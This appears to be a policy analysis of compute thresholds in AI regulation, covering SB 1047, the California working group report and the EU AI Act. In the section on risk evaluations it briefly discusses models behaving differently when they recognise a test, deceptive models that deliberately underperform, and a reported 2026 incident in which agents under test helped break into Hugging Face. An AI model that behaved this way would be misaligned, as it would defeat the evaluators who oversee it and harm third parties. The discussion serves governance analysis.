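Suppose three companies train identical models with 2 × 10^26 operations. One keeps its model in the laboratory, another sells access through a service that it can monitor and switch off, and the third publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download, which it cannot undo. A compute threshold applies equally to all three. Bommasani and colleagues say that compute has limited predictive power as a proxy for risk because it does not reflect how developers distribute a model or how widely the economy adopts it. The report contrasts Google's Gopher, which stayed closed, with OpenAI's GPT-4, which customers reached through an interface, and Meta's Llama 3.3, whose parameters anyone could download.

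*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are an imperfect proxy for the risk it creates. The paper concludes that compute should not settle high-stakes decisions, such as whether a risky activity may go ahead. Hooker gives a simple case in which capability is a poor guide to risk. Two models are trained with the same number of operations, and a compute threshold assigns them the same level of risk even though only one was trained to refuse harmful requests.

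Part of this objection applies to every measure a regulator can take before release. A test of a model's hacking ability, for example, does not show how many people will use the model. The objection is also stronger for some harms than others. The number of employers using a model largely determines how much harm it does through unfair hiring decisions. But if the concern is that a single person will use a model to make a biological weapon, it matters greatly whether that person can remove the safeguards, and hardly at all whether the model has one million users or ten million. SB 1047 was mainly about harms like the biological weapon, so the lack of an adoption figure weakens the case for its compute test less than the lack of information about release.

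Compute is also an unreliable predictor of specific abilities. Hooker points out that the best-known scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next token. Some abilities, such as writing code, improve fairly predictably with compute, while others behave erratically. No one could therefore derive the 10^26 threshold from evidence about when a particular dangerous ability appears. This is an objection to the number more than to the idea that risk rises with compute, since even an erratic ability may be more likely in a larger model.

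### Compute is moving from training to use

Until recently, developers used a great deal of computation to train a model and very little for inference, which means running the finished model to produce answers. Models can now work through a problem at length before replying, or make many attempts and choose the best, which can improve their performance considerably without more training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains that a model below a training compute threshold might therefore perform like one above it if the user uses enough computation on each answer.

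Adding inference to the count would not solve this neatly, because the total would depend on how people use the model. The same model could be below the threshold for a casual user and above it for a rich one. The same paper notes, though, that performance tends to level off with more inference, and that a model at GPT-4's level might make little use of 100,000 times more. Tools cause a similar problem without changing the model's own computation. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by Epoch AI staff and policy writers at Google DeepMind, gives the example of Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's models much better at programming by connecting them to external tools and databases.

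The same post shows that the effect of compute also depends on the phase of training in which it is used. After pre-training comes post-training, which refines the model, and since late 2024 developers have used it to teach models to reason through problems step by step. OpenAI's o1, an early result, scored 77% at its highest setting on a set of very difficult science questions, while GPT-4o scored 48%. On the hardest level of a set of mathematics problems, o1 scored 95% and GPT-4o 50%. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, but says this is a best guess and that o1 may not have started from GPT-4o. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition during a phase of training that used a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

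The best-known example supporting this argument is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, two months after the California report came out. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly a hundred times more training compute than the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that a GPT-5 on that trend would have needed 10^27 FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the actual GPT-5 probably used less than even its immediate predecessor.

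In Epoch AI's rough illustration, spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on older kinds of post-training might produce the same performance as spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on the new reasoning methods. OpenAI could therefore beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller model. Applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time, experiments and data than OpenAI had under competitive pressure. These are estimates, since Epoch AI did not have OpenAI's own figures for either model.

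On the scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a gap about as large as a year's progress among leading models. A threshold between their training compute totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5, the stronger model. The scale probably exaggerates the gap somewhat, because its benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, which the new training improves most. But Epoch AI also judged GPT-5 better at coding and search, so the result does not depend only on school-style tests.

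Whether GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5 depends on whether experiments are counted. Epoch AI's comparison covers the final training runs. It thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 once experiments are included, since projections put OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $9 billion in 2025, up from about $5 billion in 2024. A rule that counted experiments might have ranked the two models correctly, but it would have been difficult to decide which model each experiment belonged to.

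Epoch AI expected this reversal to be temporary. Until recently, most language models had used about a hundred times more compute in pre-training than in post-training, so developers could multiply post-training compute with little effect on the total. If post-training compute grew tenfold every four months, it would match pre-training compute in eight months, and further growth would then raise the total substantially. In September 2025, Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. Even if totals rise again, they will be a less reliable guide to capability than they once were, because a model that owes much of its ability to reasoning training can still match a model with a far higher total. In their joint post, the Epoch AI and Google DeepMind writers expect a plain sum of the two phases to become a steadily worse guide to capability as post-training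 grows.

### Models that learn from other models

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher" model. The student gains much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities while using 3% of the teacher's training compute. Developers have commercial reasons to do this, because small models are faster and cheaper to run. Meta, for instance, trained the smaller Llama 4 models with the help of a much larger one called Behemoth. A student model can therefore fall below a legal compute threshold even if its developer wasn't trying to evade the law.

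It is unclear how to total the training compute of a student model that learns from a larger teacher model. Suppose the teacher takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train and the student takes 10^25. If only the student's own training counts, its total is a tenth of the 10^26 threshold, even though its abilities come from a model well above it. If the teacher's training counts too, the student's total is 2.1 × 10^26. But if the developer makes ten such students and adds the teacher's compute to each, their totals sum to 2.1 × 10^27, seven times the number of operations actually performed. Each rule has a rationale, since the first measures the compute used to train the student and the second includes the compute that made the student possible.

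Synthetic data, training text written by another model, causes the same difficulty. Producing it for Microsoft's phi-4 took compute equal to about a quarter of the pre-training budget, and much of the text came from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data as training compute, while Biden's executive order did not, so the same model could have two official totals. A company that buys text from another company's model may have no way to learn how much compute went into that model.

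Developers also train "reward models", which grade a model's answers during post-training, and some use AI to build practice environments with tasks and scoring rules. Both can use a great deal of computation that ordinary counts omit. Fine-tuning is another gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 survey, notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pre-training, and that distillation and the reuse of existing models may let developers stay below thresholds entirely. Hooker had listed much the same problems two years earlier.

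Unlike the other four weaknesses, this one comes from how compute is counted, so a legislature could reduce it by specifying which computation counts. The rules would still need revising as methods changed, and they would not address the efficiency of distillation, which lets a model trained with little compute acquire abilities that took much more compute to develop. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate of a sixfold yearly reduction in compute, so the compute needed to imitate a known model may fall faster than their figure suggests.

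### Does compute still track capability?

Supporters of compute thresholds accept most of these points. Their best reply is that a threshold needs only a strong tendency, and that the general-purpose models with the most training compute have usually been the most capable. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, argued when GPT-4 was still current that frontier language models "have consistently been those trained with the most compute". Arnold and Bernardo went further in their comments to the working group, writing that bigger models are generally better even after the gains from inference, because for any fixed amount of inference, the model with more training compute tends to do better. They added that the models trained with the most compute are also the most likely to reach many users and to develop unexpected abilities.

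The best tests of this claim come from families of models that differ mainly in size. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises steadily with the logarithm of compute within Meta's model families. On average, ten times more compute adds about 0.39 to a model's score, which equals about eight months of progress at the frontier. In a rougher test, described in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow used eight Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how much extra pre-training should help. GPT-4.5 scored as well as, or slightly better than, the trend predicted for a model with ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute.

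Both tests show that compute works as a measure when models are built in much the same way. The evidence is weaker for models from different companies and years, which a law has to compare. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times its training compute, although the largest training runs grew about fivefold each year. Models with much more compute, such as Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat them. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so three times that is about 6 × 10^25. On these estimates, most of the leading models of that period would have been above the European threshold and below the American one.

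The two sets of findings are consistent if compute predicts capability well among models of the same age and type but poorly across generations. On Ho and colleagues' central estimate, about fifteen months of better algorithms make up for a tenfold cut in compute. A model trained with 10^23 operations is therefore very unlikely to rival a contemporary trained with 10^26, unless it is specialised or distilled from the larger model, but one trained with 3 × 10^25 easily could. Compute is thus precise enough for deciding which developers to look at first, but not for deciding which models are dangerous.

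After setting out their three problems, Epoch AI and its Google DeepMind co-writers still suggest using compute to identify models that deserve scrutiny, without trying to predict exactly what those models can do. Even commenters who defended compute thresholds in response to the working group's draft acknowledged significant flaws. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that compute thresholds, if lawmakers use them at all, "may function best" as an initial filter to screen cheaply for developers who may warrant a closer look. Heim and Koessler had already defended this role.

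## What does it mean to use compute as an initial filter?

Bommasani and colleagues write that if lawmakers use compute thresholds "at all", the best use may be "to cheaply screen for entities that may warrant greater scrutiny". Under SB 1047, the bill's duties, including a safety protocol and a yearly audit, applied automatically to any model that exceeded the compute and cost figures. If the same figures were used as a filter, exceeding them would lead to an examination, and the result would decide which further duties the developer owed.

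### How far the recommendation goes

Bommasani and colleagues also write that compute may still be "the most attractive option" within "the family of cost-level metrics", a group that includes measures such as dollar cost and data set size. They do not rank compute above tests of dangerous capabilities or counts of users. They call both of those promising for safety policy, though they think neither is ready yet.

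Heim and Koessler argue more broadly that compute works considerably better as an initial filter than any other proposed metric. A filter has to use something regulators can measure easily and early, which for now rules out capability tests, user numbers and estimates of risk.

### What changed between March and June

The working group's March 2025 draft called compute thresholds "currently the most attractive cost-level thresholds" and advised lawmakers to combine them with other measures. The final version keeps both points but puts them less favourably. Its advice about a filter comes after a heading against using compute alone and a list of weaknesses. "Currently the most attractive" became "may still be the most attractive", and the words "at all" imply that a legislature could reasonably do without a compute threshold.

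Bommasani and colleagues write in their closing chapter that, in the revision, they strengthened the criticism of thresholds based only on training compute, put more emphasis on updating, and added material on algorithmic efficiency, distillation and models derived from other models. They attribute the changes to further review, feedback and the pace of the technology, but don't say how much each contributed.

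Many commenters wanted thresholds that could change over time, and the working group treats this as a point of consensus. Commenters disagreed about compute thresholds. Some called them useful and necessary, while others wanted the group to dismiss them more firmly because compute is a limited proxy for risk. The group summarised the comments without naming anyone, and says it disagrees with many of the criticisms it received. On compute, it moved towards the critics but kept a role for the thresholds.

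In their April 2025 comments, Arnold and Bernardo named algorithmic efficiency, distillation and heavier use of inference as developments that could make a compute threshold obsolete. They concluded that a law needs a good way to update the threshold, while the June report includes the same three developments among its reasons for not relying on compute alone.

### Screening, then examination

Heim and Koessler argue that compute thresholds should mainly help regulators see which models might cause large-scale harm and ensure that companies put enough resources into understanding those risks. A developer that crosses the threshold therefore mostly has to produce information, by notifying the regulator, evaluating the model and assessing its risks. Other thresholds, such as scores on capability tests, should then help decide which protective measures the developer must take.

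Suppose a company plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations. It would notify the regulator before starting. After training, it would test whether the model could help a novice make a pathogen or break into computer systems. If the model scored below the danger threshold on both tests, the company would have no further obligations. If it exceeded only the hacking threshold, the company would have to guard against that misuse but would not need special protections against biological misuse.

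Some protections need to be in place before test results arrive. If someone steals a model's parameters a week after training ends, a worrying test result a month later comes too late to help. Heim and Koessler therefore allow precautionary measures based on compute alone, provided that the developer can drop them if they turn out to be unnecessary. Security measures fit this condition well because a company can relax them later, but choices made during training are harder to reverse. For example, a developer that removed biology papers from its training data as a precaution might have to do more training to make up for what the model missed.

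Heim and Koessler thought that the existing American and European rules mostly followed this pattern. President Biden's executive order, still in force when they wrote, imposed almost entirely reporting duties. Developers above the compute threshold had to notify the government, report how they protected the model's parameters and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The EU's AI Act goes further by also requiring developers to reduce systemic risks and to secure the model and the computers it runs on. It fits the pattern only to the extent that how much a developer must do depends on the risks it finds.

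Reporting duties need not cost much. Bommasani and colleagues note that companies already produce much of the relevant information for their own use. Heim and Koessler write that compute rises with spending, so a compute threshold tends to spare small developers and apply to those that can afford to comply. Evaluations cost more than notifications, though, and a filter is cheap only if the examination that follows costs much less than the full set of duties.

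### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that developers release 1,000 foundation models in a year and 20 are dangerous. A compute threshold picks out 40 models, including 15 of the dangerous ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the line | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Below the line | 5 | 955 | 960 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The threshold is useful for deciding which models to examine, but it is a poor test of danger because most of the models above it are harmless. About 38% of the models above the threshold are dangerous, compared with 2% of all models and about 0.5% of those below it. Examiners would find one dangerous model for every two or three examinations among the 40 models above the threshold, compared with one for every 192 among the other 960.

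If the examination is accurate, it releases the 25 harmless models and leaves heavier duties on the 15 dangerous ones. It does nothing about the 5 dangerous models below the line, because nobody examines them. Better tests cannot fix this. The share of dangerous models that the whole system catches is

share above the line × share of those that the examination recognises.

With perfect tests, the share of dangerous models caught is 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, or 15 of the 20. If the tests miss one in five of the dangerous models tested, the share is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, or 12 of the 20. Better tests cannot raise the share above 0.75.

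A filter can make a lower compute threshold affordable. Suppose an examination costs a developer 1 unit, the full duties cost 10, and a lower threshold would capture 120 models, 19 of them dangerous. The table compares four rules, assuming the examinations make no mistakes.

| Rule | Models examined | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models under full duties | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
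| Compute alone, 40 models above the line | 0 | 15 | 25 | 400 |
| Compute as a filter, same line | 40 | 15 | 0 | 190 |
| Compute as a filter, lower line | 120 | 19 | 0 | 310 |
| Examine every model | 1,000 | 20 | 0 | 1,200 |

With the lower line, the filter covers four more of the dangerous models than compute alone does, and still costs less. This is a strong argument for using compute as a filter, because a false alarm leads to an examination instead of years of unnecessary compliance. But the savings depend on the cost of an examination, which must be below 6.25 units with the original line and below 1.75 units with the lower one.

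Developers improve models after pre-training, which is another reason to set the filter low. Heim and Koessler cite 2023 papers by Davidson and colleagues and by Villalobos and Atkinson, which estimate that these improvements can raise a model's capabilities as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. At the top of that range, a model pre-trained with 10^25 operations could perform like one pre-trained with 2 × 10^26. Heim and Koessler would still count only pre-training, because fine-tuning adds little compute and other companies often fine-tune the same model many times. In their examples, fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and the most it added was 14%, apart from one small robotics model. Post-training has grown a great deal since they wrote, which weakens the first of these reasons. A legislature that still wanted to count only pre-training could set a lower threshold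 to allow for the compute it leaves out.

Examiners might not notice a filter losing its accuracy. Suppose a year later, better algorithms let developers build five of the 15 dangerous models with much less compute, and five harmless models take their places above the line. Examiners would now find 10 dangerous models among the 40, and they might conclude that AI had become safer. But there would still be 20 dangerous models, half of them below the line. To detect the change, someone would also have to examine a sample of the smaller models.

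### Releasing the harmless models

A filter also needs a way to let models out, which Arnold and Bernardo discuss in more detail than Bommasani and colleagues do. They suggest exemption processes that could free a model from some duties if it had not materially added to a particular risk after months of use, or if people had stopped using it. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the developer must produce evidence, whether an exemption is permanent, and whether it follows a formula or someone's judgement. They would also have to decide who grants it, which Arnold and Bernardo say could be the developer itself, an independent certifier or a regulator.

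The most important choice is who decides whether a model is harmless. If developers could certify their own models, the law would repeat the weakness of New York's hiring law, under which each employer judged for itself whether the rules applied. A regulator would be more independent, but several commenters on the draft doubted that California's government had enough technical expertise. Others pointed out that independent evaluators often struggle to get access to the models, and that the field lacks agreed standards.

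The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital civil rights and liberties nonprofit, argued in its comments that a summary rating such as "low" or "medium" risk has limited value by itself, because flaws in the tests often undermine the conclusions. It wanted developers to publish enough detail for independent experts to repeat the tests, and it asked the working group to consider how to encourage developers to let qualified outsiders test models before release. CDT was writing about transparency in general, but its concerns matter more when a test result can free a company from legal duties.

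CDT also observed that developers increasingly improve their models through frequent small updates, which can add up to a considerable change. A model that passed its examination in January might therefore be much more capable by December without any large new training run. CDT suggested that developers update their transparency reports at regular intervals as well as at major releases. The same schedule would suit repeat examinations, because one of the 25 harmless models could otherwise become dangerous after the regulator had cleared it.

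Arnold and Bernardo also recommend carve-outs, which exempt a whole class of developers from a law, and tiered duties, which ask less of some developers than of others. *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) lists both among the tools that make compute thresholds work best. Tiered duties suit a filter better. If a law excluded small companies and a start-up had trained two of the 15 dangerous models, the system would miss those two as well as the five below the threshold. A lighter tier could still require the start-up to report and test its models, with less paperwork.

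### Models below the line

Arnold and Bernardo call compute "an excellent initial filter" and recommend pairing it with capability evaluations. They argue that evaluations follow risk more closely and will adapt better as the technology changes. They also think compute thresholds are hard to evade, and Heim and Koessler explain why. With a given model design and training method, a developer that cuts compute to stay below the threshold also gets a weaker and probably less risky model. Distillation is an obvious exception.

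How much the pairing helps depends on how lawmakers combine the two tests. If evaluations apply only to models above the compute line, they will clear the 25 harmless models there but miss the five dangerous ones below it. To catch those five, the law would also have to cover any model that scored above the danger mark, whatever its compute. Lawmakers would then need a way to choose which small models to test, because testing all 960 would defeat the purpose of a filter.

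Regulators could sensibly start with models derived from those above the threshold. Arnold and Bernardo suggest that a law could cover just one of several similar models where covering them all would only duplicate paperwork. But rules meant to prevent particular uses or risks may have to extend to derivatives and distillations. If three of the five missed models in the example were distilled from models among the 15, a duty to report distilled versions would bring them to the regulator's attention with very few extra examinations. The other two might be specialised models trained from scratch, which regulators would need another way to find.

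Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and say that rules outside the regulation of general-purpose models would partly address those risks. They think most requirements in a complete system of AI law should not depend on training compute. This approach is reasonable, but it helps only where the other rules exist. The EU law that sets a compute threshold also includes a way to cover models below it.

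Arnold and Bernardo had asked the working group to say more about pairing compute with capability evaluations. The final version recommends using compute as a filter and discusses risk evaluations under a separate principle, but it does not explain how the two would work together. They had also asked for four more considerations in choosing a threshold: how closely it tracks risk, how hard it is to evade, how clear it is and how well it adapts. The final version still highlights only three considerations, although its discussion of compute addresses some of those they proposed.

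CDT commented briefly on thresholds, without asking the group to reject compute. It was "encouraged" that the draft discussed how other metrics could complement compute, and it said that methods for deciding whom AI rules cover deserved further investigation.

The commenters who did want a firmer dismissal have a serious argument if they were worried about models the filter would miss. Models below the threshold are never examined, so the later stage cannot correct a mistake in excluding them. Hooker's evidence that some small models outperform larger ones supports this concern. Heim and Koessler complain that her essay lacks nuance about what compute thresholds can and should do. Their complaint is fair about harmless large models, since a filter does not commit a regulator to treating them as dangerous, but it does not answer the worry about small dangerous ones. How serious that worry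 is depends on how many such models exist, which a regulator will not learn by examining only models above the threshold.

The AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* takes no position on compute thresholds. The Alliance, which promotes open-source AI, argued instead that the biggest unknown was the risk created when people use a model. Summarising a restaurant menu and summarising a patient's symptoms are the same technical task, but a mistake in the second could hurt someone. Neither a compute filter nor a pre-release test distinguishes between these uses. The Alliance wanted each participant to manage the risks it understands best, so that model developers would not have to supervise every use. That makes sense for a hospital, which can check the summaries its staff rely on. It offers much less protection against someone who downloads an open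 model to help make a weapon, because the only participant close to that use is the person trying to cause harm.

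## Can risk evaluations or downstream impact decide who is covered?

A compute filter doesn't determine what should happen to the models it selects. Bommasani and colleagues name two measures that could, the results of risk evaluations and downstream impact, and call both "promising for safety and corporate governance policy". They reason that laws meant to change how developers behave usually aim to stop people misusing models, to limit harm from ordinary use on a large scale, or both. They hold that a threshold should match its purpose, so tests of dangerous capabilities suit a law against misuse, and measures of impact suit a law against harm from wide use.

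The working group concedes that risk evaluations and downstream impact both have practical problems as measures. Events and research since June 2025 make the problems with evaluations look larger and the problems with counting users look somewhat smaller.

### Which tests could a law rely on?

Bommasani and colleagues write that the question of which risk evaluations are trustworthy enough "looms in the air", and elsewhere that AI evaluation lacks a rigorous science. A rough test may be good enough for a company's own research, but a legal trigger has to give the same answer whoever runs the test, because large costs depend on the result.

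Small choices in the test procedure can decide whether a model is covered. If a model breaks into a test system in 10% of attempts, the probability that it succeeds at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A developer that allowed one attempt per task would report a success rate near 10%, while an outside laboratory that allowed ten would report about 65%. If the law set its threshold at 50%, the two could honestly disagree about whether it applied. A statute or regulator would have to fix the number of attempts, the tools and the time allowed, and revise them as better methods appeared.

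Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, makes the results harder to interpret if the model behaves differently in the two. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model assists with a harmful request in 30% of ordinary conversations but in only 5% of those it identifies as tests. If it identifies 60% of the tests, the measured rate will be 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15%. A law with a 20% threshold would not cover the model. Testers could correct the figure only if they separately estimated how often the model had identified the test. Heim and Koessler warn about deceptive models that deliberately do badly, which are an extreme case of the same problem. These errors mostly clear models that deserve scrutiny.

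Test results are also available only once there is a model to test, as the report's point about determination time implies, and some abilities are discovered even later. According to a recital of the EU AI Act, people may understand a model's full range of abilities better once it is on the market.

In 2026, AI models caused harm while they were still being tested. *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), an article in the Portuguese business newspaper ECO, reports that during OpenAI's testing, about 700 autonomous agents running on its models helped break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic reported similar events. A trigger based on evaluation results could not have helped, because the harm came before there were any results. A duty to contain models securely during testing has to depend on something the developer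 knows beforehand, and training compute is the obvious candidate. Heim and Koessler allow for precautionary measures based on compute alone, and that position looks stronger after these incidents than it did in 2024.

### Institutes, company frameworks and auditors

Bommasani and colleagues think pre-deployment testing by the U.S. AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute, both government bodies, "may provide some guidance". They also hope that companies' safety frameworks will lead to an industry consensus, and they would like outside auditors to harmonise the results so that every company faces the same standard.

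A public institute has less interest than a developer in a favourable result. But a legal trigger would need more than guidance, since someone would need the power to test a model whose developer preferred not to share it. European law includes such a power. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office, the European Commission unit that enforces the EU's AI Act, may evaluate a model itself when the developer's information is insufficient.

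Safety frameworks are policies in which a developer names levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards it will apply when a model reaches each one. They are attractive as a legal trigger because companies have already done much of the work of setting thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues value the frameworks for stating explicit thresholds tied to measured capabilities, which no legislature has managed to write from scratch.

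Each company defines its own risk levels. One framework might put a model at its "high" cyber level when the model can find a serious flaw in widely used software unaided, and another when the model substantially helps an expert find one. The same model could then be "high" at one company and not at the other. If a law attached duties to each company's own level, the company whose definition covered more models would carry the heavier burden, and both would have a reason to narrow their definitions. New York's hiring law has a similar weakness, but here the regulated firm could also rewrite the test. Shared levels would remove the advantage of a narrow definition, but someone would have to choose them, and a regulator would again face the question of which tests are trustworthy.

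Uncertain test results also cause problems. A developer's tests may not settle whether a model has reached a level, and a cautious developer will then apply the stronger safeguards anyway and keep testing. That is sensible company policy, but if the law attaches paperwork, audits or fines to the level, the cautious developer takes on duties that a careless one with identical results avoids. Lawmakers could instead apply the duties unless the developer shows that its model is below the level. That would reward good testing and guard against reading too much into a model's failure on a test. It would also cover many harmless models as tests became too easy for new systems and could no longer show that a model was below the level.

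Outside auditing is meant to deal with self-interested definitions and results. Europe is the best place to see how ready it is, because developers of very capable models there must use outside experts to test them, as Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told ECO. The supporting institutions are still forming. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the qualifications and independence that evaluators need, and in its *Call for participants* the Commission asks experts for advice on evaluating the riskiest models. Virkkunen also said that AI companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If so, an auditor who relies on a company's records may not know either.

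One of the working group's suggestions would also rely on evaluations more than this evidence supports. In the report's chapter on incident reporting, Bommasani and colleagues suggest that a developer could earn an exemption from mandatory reports by doing enough testing before release and publishing a summary. The exemption would reward testing, but it would also stop the reports that show what the tests missed. A lighter reporting duty would keep some of the incentive to test without losing all of the information about incidents.

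### Counting the people who use a model

Downstream impact is hard to measure for a simpler reason. The developer of a closed model can count its customers, but the developer of an open model may not know how many people use it, because anyone can download the model and offer it to others. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that other kinds of market monitoring may be necessary, but don't say which.

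*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) mainly proposes collecting figures on a model's reach from whoever makes it available to users, whether or not that organisation built it. A company that runs an open model on its servers knows how many customers it has, even if the developer does not. The Joint Research Centre (2025), the European Commission's science service, published the study as one of six by outside experts on how to apply the AI Act. The study does not state the Commission's position.

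Reach, on their definition, is the number of people who interact directly with a model. Typing a question into a chatbot counts, and reading an article that someone else generated with it does not, since otherwise nearly every internet user would be within reach of every major model. Each month, every sizeable host would report three numbers for each general-purpose model it offers:

- registered users of a website or app who sent the model more than N requests;
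- internet addresses that did the same without registering;
- customers who sent more than N requests through an API, an interface that lets other software use the model.

The regulator would add these up across all hosts to get the model's monthly total. N should be above one, to leave out people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users.

Suppose an open model is available in two places. A chat website has 1,500,000 registered users and 400,000 unregistered addresses. A cloud company has 2,000 API customers, one of which runs a homework app with 900,000 users of its own. The API figure alone would badly understate the second route, since it counts the homework app as a single customer. Under the proposal, the app's owner also reports, and the total is

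1,500,000 + 400,000 + 2,000 + 900,000 = 2,802,000.

The method counts some people twice, such as those who use the model through both the website and the app, but Röttger and colleagues think the effect would be negligible. They expect the reporting threshold to be some thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of hosts. They expect the threshold at which reach counts towards a model's legal status to be much higher, probably in the millions. Nobody knows how usage is distributed, so they would start collecting reports several months before setting either threshold.

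They reject easier measures. Downloads, social media mentions and search traffic show that a model is popular but not how many people used it last month, and some of these figures are easy to inflate. Surveys fail because most people know they use ChatGPT but not which model version answered them.

This makes a user threshold much more workable than it looked when the working group wrote. The threshold still would not be externally verifiable, since Röttger and colleagues think outsiders would find it very hard to reconstruct the figures. A host that filed nothing would look the same as one with too few users to report, so a regulator would need the power to inspect hosts. The proposal also leaves open whether the AI Act allows anyone to demand the reports. And the heavier duties would fall on the model's developer, who might have had no dealings with the hosts that made the model popular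 and might be unable to withdraw it.

The proposal leaves out people who run a model privately on their own computers, because they are too few to affect a count in the millions. That is reasonable for the harms Röttger and colleagues have in mind, such as a political or cultural bias that shifts opinion slightly across millions of conversations. They write that these harms are "almost certainly materialising right now", but they think reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. The omission matters a great deal for misuse, since a private user may be the person a law is meant to stop. A user threshold therefore suits only one of the two aims that make evaluations and impact promising, and it would add little to a law against catastrophic misuse.

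Bommasani and colleagues also want a measure of impact to reflect the kind of use, which is a separate difficulty. Röttger and colleagues assume that a regulator cannot know the content of users' conversations, and their study excludes use in critical settings. By their count, a model that ten hospitals use to sort emergency patients has less reach than one behind a popular app for writing birthday poems.

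Regulating the hospital's system is easier than counting such uses and placing the duty on the model's developer. The AI Act does this in a separate chapter on high-risk systems. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the EU has postponed these rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

### How the European mixed test works

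The EU AI Act combines compute, evaluations and reach in a single classification. Article 51 gives compute a slightly smaller role than the working group suggests when it calls compute the default criterion. A general-purpose model is subject to the heavier duties if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have such capabilities, so compute serves as evidence for a test that is officially about what the model can do.

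A developer can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission's *Article 52*, an official guide to the procedure, says that developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that they will meet it, and may contest the classification at the same time. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, adds that developers should estimate the total compute before starting a large training run. If the Commission rejects a developer's arguments, the heavier duties stay in place. The procedure gives developers the way out that a filter needs, while leaving the decision to the Commission.

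A model can enter the category by four routes.

| Route | Who starts it | What counts | When it can begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute presumption | The developer, by notifying the Commission | More than 10^25 operations | Before training, from an estimate |
| Capability | The developer, by notifying the Commission | Benchmarks and other technical evidence | Usually after training |
| Commission's own decision | The Commission | The criteria in Annex XIII | Whenever it has the evidence |
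| Qualified alert | The scientific panel, after which the Commission decides | The criteria in Annex XIII | Whenever the panel has the evidence |

Some of the further criteria in Annex XIII describe how the developer made the model, such as the number of parameters, the size of the data set, and the cost, time or energy that training took. Others concern the model's test results and its reach. The European Commission's preliminary view is that the degree of autonomy or the use of tools can be decisive for models behind AI agents. That would address one gap in a compute count, which does not measure the ability a model gains from tools.

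On paper, the Commission can cover a cheap model that turns out to be dangerous without waiting for new legislation. SB 1047 had no way to cover such a model if it was trained cheaply from scratch. The wording still leaves three gaps that would matter to anyone copying the design.

The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. This threshold rises as the technology improves, so lawmakers do not have to keep revising it as they would a fixed compute figure. But it depends on how capable the leading models are, not on how dangerous a given model is. Suppose that in 2026 only the best models can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and that in 2028 a cheap model can do the same while the best models have advanced much further. The cheap model would be as dangerous as the 2026 models were, but it would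 not match the most advanced models of 2028. The Commission's discretionary route might not cover it either, because that route requires capabilities or an impact "equivalent" to the same moving standard. A generous reading could cover the model, but its developer would have grounds to contest that reading.

The definition can also include too much. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), a legal analysis, notes that the Act's classification rule, read literally, would cover one of the most advanced models even if near-perfect safeguards meant it posed no systemic risk. It therefore argues that the Commission should have to show systemic risk as well as high capability. That would be fairer to careful developers, but it would require the difficult risk measurement that the presumption was meant to avoid.

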